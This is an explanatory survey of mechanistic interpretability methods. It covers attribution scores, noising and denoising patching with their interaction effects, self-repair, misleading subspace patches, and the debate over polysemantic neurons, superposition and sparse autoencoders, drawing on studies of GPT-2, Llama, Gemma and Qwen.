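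Arora and colleagues also checked what the selected neurons do. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of the same model. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and strengthened or weakened each group. Intervening on five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their supposed role. Intervening on the sixth, "state", did not change it at any strength they tried, although its neurons had high scores and sensible descriptions.

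### Checking a score

RelP comes from the saliency tradition, but its scores now help researchers choose components for causal experiments. Whether a result comes from a saliency method or an intervention is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it. It is more useful to know whether the scores have been checked against real interventions. The scores for the neurons in Llama have been, while an attention map published without an ablation has not.

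The check should include components with low scores. Researchers often patch only the highest-scoring components, which can reveal false positives but not components that the method has missed. *AtP* recommends setting aside the high-scoring components and patching random samples of the rest. If 300 randomly chosen low-scoring neurons all have negligible effects, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scoring neurons have larger effects. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so a few hundred of them could still have larger effects.

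A random sample can also improve the scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes patching 256 neurons per layer in Gemma 2 9B, including a small sample from across the range of scores. The researchers then shifted the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the median error in that sample. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. When they calculated the shift from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Corrections carried over from earlier prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual recall in two models, but raised it by 52% on sentences about names in one of those models.

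To show that a saliency score is trustworthy, a researcher would first have to specify the intervention it is meant to predict, including the replacement value and the output measure. The researcher should replace a word with another that fits the sentence, because deleting it can itself disturb the model. The researcher would then predict the size and direction of each effect on new prompts, intervene on a random sample of high-scoring and low-scoring words, heads or neurons, and compare the results with the predictions. The scores should also predict the effects better than a simpler method, such as ranking heads by their attention weights or neurons by how much their activations differ between the original and altered prompts. Passing these tests would justify some trust in the method for that model and that kind of prompt, but only for changes to one part at a time.

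## Can one component's effect be isolated?

The same head can get very different scores depending on whether a researcher corrupts it in a clean run (noising) or restores it in a corrupted run (denoising). This challenges an assumption behind intervening on heads and neurons, which is that the change in output after changing one part is that part's contribution. Two toy models show how much the two scores can differ.

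Suppose heads A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. In the OR model, the output is 1 if at least one head writes 1, so A's noising effect is 0, because B still writes 1, and its denoising effect is 1. In the AND model, the output is 1 only if both heads write 1, so A's noising effect is 1 and its denoising effect is 0. The table also includes a third model, which sums the two heads.

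| Output | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction effect | Noising effect of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| A plus B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A has an effect that doesn't depend on B only in the third model. The separate noising effects of A and B sum to 0 in the OR model and 2 in the AND model, although corrupting both heads together lowers the output by 1 in each model.

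### What the rest of the model carries

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this problem affects activation patching in general. With $Y(p, q)$ again standing for the output on prompt $p$ when the component has its value from prompt $q$, the interaction effect is

$$Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) + Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

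The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is the sum of three terms: the component's denoising effect, the effect of restoring everything except the component, and the interaction effect. In the AND model the first two are zero, so the entire difference comes from the interaction, and there is no fact about how much of it is due to A. Papers also use "natural indirect effect" inconsistently, some for the noising effect and others for the denoising effect.

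The residual stream makes interactions between components hard to avoid. Patching a head changes the vector it adds to the stream, but leaves in place what earlier layers and the other heads in its layer added when the model ran on the original prompt. Later layers process the sum non-linearly, so the effect of the head's vector depends on what else is in the stream.

The size of the interaction depends on three things:

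$$\text{interaction effect} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses it. $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature (matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers add the two effects. It is small if the prompts are very similar. Suppose the output is the product of two heads, A and B, and the corrupted prompt lowers each from 1 to 0.9. A's noising effect is then 0.1, its denoising effect is 0.09, and the interaction is 0.01.

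Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models twice, once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the "later year" task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
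|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

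For subject-verb agreement, the direction of patching hardly matters. In the last two rows, a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other, so a claim about the "most important heads" means little without the direction of patching.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from a known program. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects usually just add up. A method that does well on these models may therefore still do badly on a trained one.

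### Name movers and their backups

The circuit for sentences about Mary and John provides an example of interactions in a trained model. The table gives average effects on the logit difference for six of the circuit's heads, using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
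| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.960 | +0.706 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Restoring it in the corrupted run brings back "Mary", which no longer appears in the prompt. Corrupting it in the clean run causes a loss of only 0.294, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the damage. With noising alone, head 9.6 ranks 142nd and even seems to harm the model.

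Head 5.5 behaves more like a head in the AND model. It helps to signal which name is repeated, but restoring that signal alone has almost no effect when the sentence contains no "Mary" for the name movers to copy. Ranking heads by denoising effect would put eight of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads outside the top 26, while ranking them by noising effect puts all nine inside. Each top 26 therefore includes heads that the other leaves out.

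Groups of heads interact too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the two groups acted independently, replacing all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19. It fell by only 3.68, less than when the circuit alone was replaced, and this was true of 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact but towards the wrong one when it has been replaced, so there is no single measure of how much they contribute.

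The drop of 1.44 is also about three times the gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported when they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with average values. The experiments differ in other ways, but a circuit's faithfulness evidently depends on how the rest of the model is ablated.

The backup heads do not all respond the same way when the three name movers are ablated. If a head is a backup for the name movers, its noising effect should grow after the ablation. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads as similar to name movers, but for three of these four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the noising effect changed by no more than 0.02. The effect of head 10.2, by contrast, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

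Head 10.7, a negative name mover, changed more than any of the backup heads when the name movers were removed. Its effect went from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the apparent compensation by other heads therefore seems to come from this one head no longer reducing support for the right answer.

A head's interaction effect shows only that its influence depends on the rest of the model, not which part it depends on. So although the three unresponsive heads all have negative interaction effects, they don't necessarily duplicate the name movers.

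### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call it self-repair when later components offset the loss of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated whole attention layers by substituting activations from other prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer with how far that score fell when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose the ablated layer's output.

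In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2's backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. But the Chinchilla model shows similar backup behavior and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

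Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair in every model family they tested, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

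Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

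Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they regard the figure as rough.

They traced another part to neurons that partly cancel what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this cancellation. In over 40% of the cases examined for one head of Llama 7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts, so one can't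 apply the same correction to every prompt.

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but gave this up as a general explanation after finding that layer normalisation causes part of the repair. They suggest that the rest may be a side effect of each layer improving on the current guess at the next token, so that a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. This fits their finding that backup name movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which counts against the explanation.

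Partial repair may not matter much to someone who just wants to find a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the others, so even a large reduction in their measured effects rarely hides them. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, as are heads like 9.9 in GPT-2 small, where repair is almost complete.

### Activations that no prompt produces

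Ablation and patching can also put a model in a state that it would never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disk of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first case into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disk. Enough patches of this kind will produce values outside the natural range unless the natural values form a box whose sides line up with the neuron axes.

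Grant and colleagues also tested three other common kinds of intervention, including sparse autoencoders, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the unnatural part of the change has no effect on later layers. But if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, the experiment may measure a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

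The choice of ablation affects how far the model departs from its normal operation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head of Pythia 160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Zero ablation shrank the normalisation scale on every such token, mean ablation did so on 98.75% of them, and replacing the head's output with its output on other text did so on 90.66%. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could raise the logit of the correct token even where the head had been increasing it. No attention or MLP layer came after that head, so only the change in scale could have caused the rise.

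Corrupting the prompt with random noise can have similar results. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise made head 0.10 of GPT-2 small appear harmful by some measures, although the head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, the head largely stopped attending to the first "John".

### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

Researchers don't always patch a whole component. They may patch only one direction in its activations, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden units and then into an output:

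$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on $x = 5$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for $x = 5$, so the direction appears to carry the input, but the patch works only by activating the second unit, which is never active in a normal run.

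To look for the same thing in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired output, to learn directions that transfer the name order from one sentence to the other. A successful transfer makes the model prefer the wrong name. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so anything above 100% means the preference has reversed. The "disconnected part" of each learned direction is the part that has no effect on the output of the next weight matrix.

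| What they patched, in layer 8 | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| A learned direction in the stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference, even though patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. As in the toy network, removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a genuine representation of position.

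Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because the output ignores any change in which the third unit rises by twice as much as the second falls. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching this remainder from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct answer. Wu and colleagues also think that flipping 4.2% of answers should count as a failure to find anything, since a logit difference can halve without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as a measure, arguing that three components with such an effect would be enough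 to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right that losing most of an effect in this way doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. But the two sides hardly disagree about the MLP itself. Wu and colleagues could flip only 4% of answers through the MLP, against 70% through the residual stream, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. A reader who saw only the 46.7% figure might have concluded the opposite.

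Comparing the part's effect with the whole component's effect reveals this case without the disputed test. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole effect only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. The sum is exact in the toy network, which is linear. The misleading direction has an effect of +4, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of −4, and the third unit has an effect of +4, which gives the correct total of 4. If the effects in GPT-2's MLP also added up exactly, everything outside the learned direction would have a combined effect of 54.7 points in the opposite direction.

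Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5 0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. They attribute most of the excess to training that keeps rewarding a larger effect. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of the whole input, rather than to maximize its own, removed most of the excess. By their standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

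Heads and neurons are less prone to this problem because the architecture defines them, so no training procedure can tune them to maximise an effect. But a neuron is also a direction in its MLP's activations, and it can have a larger effect than the whole MLP if the other neurons offset it. A researcher who reports only the neurons with the largest effects is likely to pick such cases.

### Both effects, and the combinations they miss

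Even so, patching can measure something useful. Measuring the denoising and noising effects of every head in GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs and two ordinary runs per prompt pair, and the difference between the two effects gives the interaction effect without further runs. If the two effects agree, one can reasonably call the result the head's contribution for that prompt pair. A much larger denoising effect suggests that other parts can do the same job, while a much larger noising effect suggests that the head needs other parts to be active.

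Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that such an interaction should be reported as a finding, not removed as an error. They cite a study of a stomach infection in which drinking alcohol was linked to a higher risk in younger people and a lower risk in older people, a difference that a single figure for the effect of alcohol would have hidden.

Using very similar prompts makes the two effects agree better, but it also narrows the question. When the corrupted prompt only swaps Mary and John, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, and either holding the normalisation scale fixed or patching single paths. These precautions reduce side effects, but later heads and neurons can still respond to a patched path.

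Patching components in groups can reveal overlap that single patches miss, but only in the groups tested. In the "later year" task, mean-ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowers the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects, so each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other.

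Reporting both effects for every component can't replace testing combinations of components. Suppose three heads each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is 1 if at least two of them write 1. Corrupting one head on the clean prompt leaves two writing 1, so the output doesn't change. Restoring one head on the corrupted prompt doesn't change it either, because the other two still write 0. Every head therefore has a noising effect, a denoising effect and an interaction effect of 0, even though the three heads together determine the output. If the output instead required at least five of nine heads to write 1, no group of fewer than five would show an effect in either direction.

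Real networks are rarely so abrupt, and self-repair is usually incomplete, so patching a single component generally has some effect. But testing components one at a time can't rule out such arrangements, and testing every combination would take a very large number of runs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 groups of three and about 481 million groups of five, and its neurons form about 680 million pairs. Wang and colleagues could find the backup heads without such a search because they already had a hypothesis about which three heads to remove together.

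## Are heads and neurons the right units?

A researcher might ablate a neuron, measure its noising and denoising effects, and correctly conclude that it raises the logit for "she" after "nurse". But if the neuron also responds to Portuguese verbs and closing brackets in code, that result explains little about what the neuron does. Ablation can show that a part matters, but explaining a model in terms of its parts also requires parts that a person can describe.

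### Neurons with unrelated triggers

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to an image classifier and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Barez and colleagues use a causal definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if it activates strongly for each of two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both. The cat-and-car neuron would not qualify if intervening on its response to cars left the model's behaviour on cars unchanged.

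Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. The Effective Altruism Forum page *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of two connected neurons that each encode five features. The weight between them governs 25 connections between features, so a researcher who finds that this weight matters still has 25 possible explanations.

Early attempts to describe neurons in language models went badly. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

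Researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the description can also change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of nouns. It would look like a neuron for ingredients in a collection of recipes and like a neuron for team line-ups in a collection of match reports, and neither description would hold for the other collection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this dependence on the dataset among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons.

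### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is anything in the model that corresponds to a concept a person can understand. Two numbers, for example, can hold three features with these directions:

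$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, the two numbers are (1, 0). A later component can read each feature by taking the dot product of these numbers with that feature's direction, which gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct answer. If the first two features are present together, the same calculation gives ½, ½ and 0, so both are read at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. With hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two, many more directions can fit with barely any overlap.

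Neither number in this example has a clear meaning, although each feature has a clear direction. Changing the first number alters what later components read for all three features, so even an exact intervention on that number would target the wrong unit.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for neurons that respond to several features. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The features do not interfere and there are enough neurons for both, yet each neuron responds to both features. Rotating the coordinates would give each feature its own axis, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than neurons.

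Evidence from language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes to search for over 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers seemed to hold many features in superposition, whereas middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the wider context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that neurons explained its activations less fully and less clearly than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

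### Sparse autoencoders and their error

If features are directions that overlap, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations $x$ at one point in the model, turns them into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = g\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

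Here $g$ is a non-linear function, often the one that sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a network with so many units could copy its input. Training therefore also rewards it for using few features at a time, which makes it more likely to give each recurring pattern its own unit. In the example with three features, it could learn $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ as its directions. A researcher could then strengthen the second feature alone, which is impossible by changing a single number.

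A related tool, the transcoder, learns sparse features that reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that the main evidence for both is that their learned features score as more interpretable than neurons in automated tests.

The rebuilt activations never match the original ones exactly, so there is always an error term:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

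Running the model on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ makes its predictions worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and is two years old, so newer autoencoders may well do better.

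Researchers can instead keep the error term $\varepsilon$ and add it back, which leaves the model's behaviour intact, but the circuit may then contain a part that nobody can interpret. In the standard test that Arora and colleagues used, $\varepsilon$ can be a component of an autoencoder circuit.

Learned features have ambiguities too. A feature may split into several in a larger autoencoder. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature does. Unlike a neuron, whose activation the model itself computes, a learned feature is a direction found by another network, so the result of intervening on it also depends on how that network was trained.

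### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because most counted the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output is computed from the activations by the down-projection, the matrix made up of the neurons' output vectors. For example, a neuron with the output vector (1, −1, 1, 1) and an activation of 2 adds (2, −2, 2, 2) to the residual stream. Preserving this contribution takes one activation before the down-projection but four coordinates after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, each output vector has 4,096 coordinates.

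On subject-verb agreement in that model, counting activations before the down-projection made circuits about 100 times smaller. Circuits of autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller when scored with integrated gradients. Scoring with RelP closed this gap. Circuits of about 200 neurons were then as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features, and the neuron circuits had no error term. Neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when scored on single sentences rather than matched pairs, which matters because most text does not come in matched pairs.

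The researchers also examined one neuron across 50 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to an automated description, the neuron responds to "is" in phrases about state capitals. By changing its strength, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This is good evidence that the neuron has a describable effect, although all 50 questions have the same form.

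When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons for agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the model's preference. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily unless someone first groups and describes them.

Some learned features may duplicate existing neurons rather than provide an alternative to them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found many transcoder features that each track a single neuron. Each of these features reads from and writes to the same directions as its neuron, and is active at the same times.

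### Was superposition a misreading?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in image models but now rejects the hypothesis. One test used InceptionV1, the image classifier in which much of this work began. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With later architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. The model's size and training data hadn't changed, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret.

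Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions responded to broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If small networks pack unrelated concepts together, these neurons should instead have been the most likely to respond to unrelated things.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In newer models the activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Many of a neuron's triggers that seem unrelated developed from an earlier one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase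 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These figures come from preliminary audits in an informal essay, and Cammarata says they depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. They also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and criteria have changed.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among neurons. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons all read from and write to a stream of only 768 numbers. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, the toy example with three features describes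 the stream fairly well, and a neuron may still be a sensible thing to ablate.

### Ablating nine activations in ten

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how many neurons a model needs at once. The experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

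This shows that a few neurons do most of the computation on any one token, but those neurons could still be polysemantic. To test this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and how later parts use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

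They then had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- Detection: given only the description, a second model judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. With these predictions in place of the real values, the model recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had done, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
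- Synthesis: the descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder. The simulation test is more informative because it shows whether a description captures enough of the neuron's activity to keep the model working. But it covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence and the descriptions are most accurate.

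### What a neuron writes

Descriptions of neurons usually cover what activates them, but a neuron's effect on the model depends on its output vector. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, therefore judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in the 28th layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active in prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both topics involve the name John (the program is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's), and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

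Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than polysemanticity. It concerns what a neuron writes at one moment, so a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative could pass. Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as a concept. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the "John" neuron is polysemantic if the program and the Gospel are the two concepts, but not if the name is the only concept. Tigges and colleagues make a similar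 point and prefer to ask how many computational roles a neuron has.

### Fewer in proportion, more in number

Goodfire's figure for sparsity came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep was about twenty times as high. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no experts.

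| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 92.2% also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Goodfire did not ablate. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study does not yet include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

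These counts are upper limits, because both studies kept the neurons with the strongest activations, and a ranking by causal effect might need fewer. The 286,000 neurons far exceed the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed in Llama, but the two sets preserve different things. The 200 only have to maintain a preference between two forms of a verb, while everything outside the MLPs runs as usual. The 286,000 have to maintain the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, on whatever text comes next. Neurons can therefore be good units for explaining one narrow contrast even in a model where nobody could list everything that contributes to a single prediction. Neither count measures how many of the neurons a person could describe.

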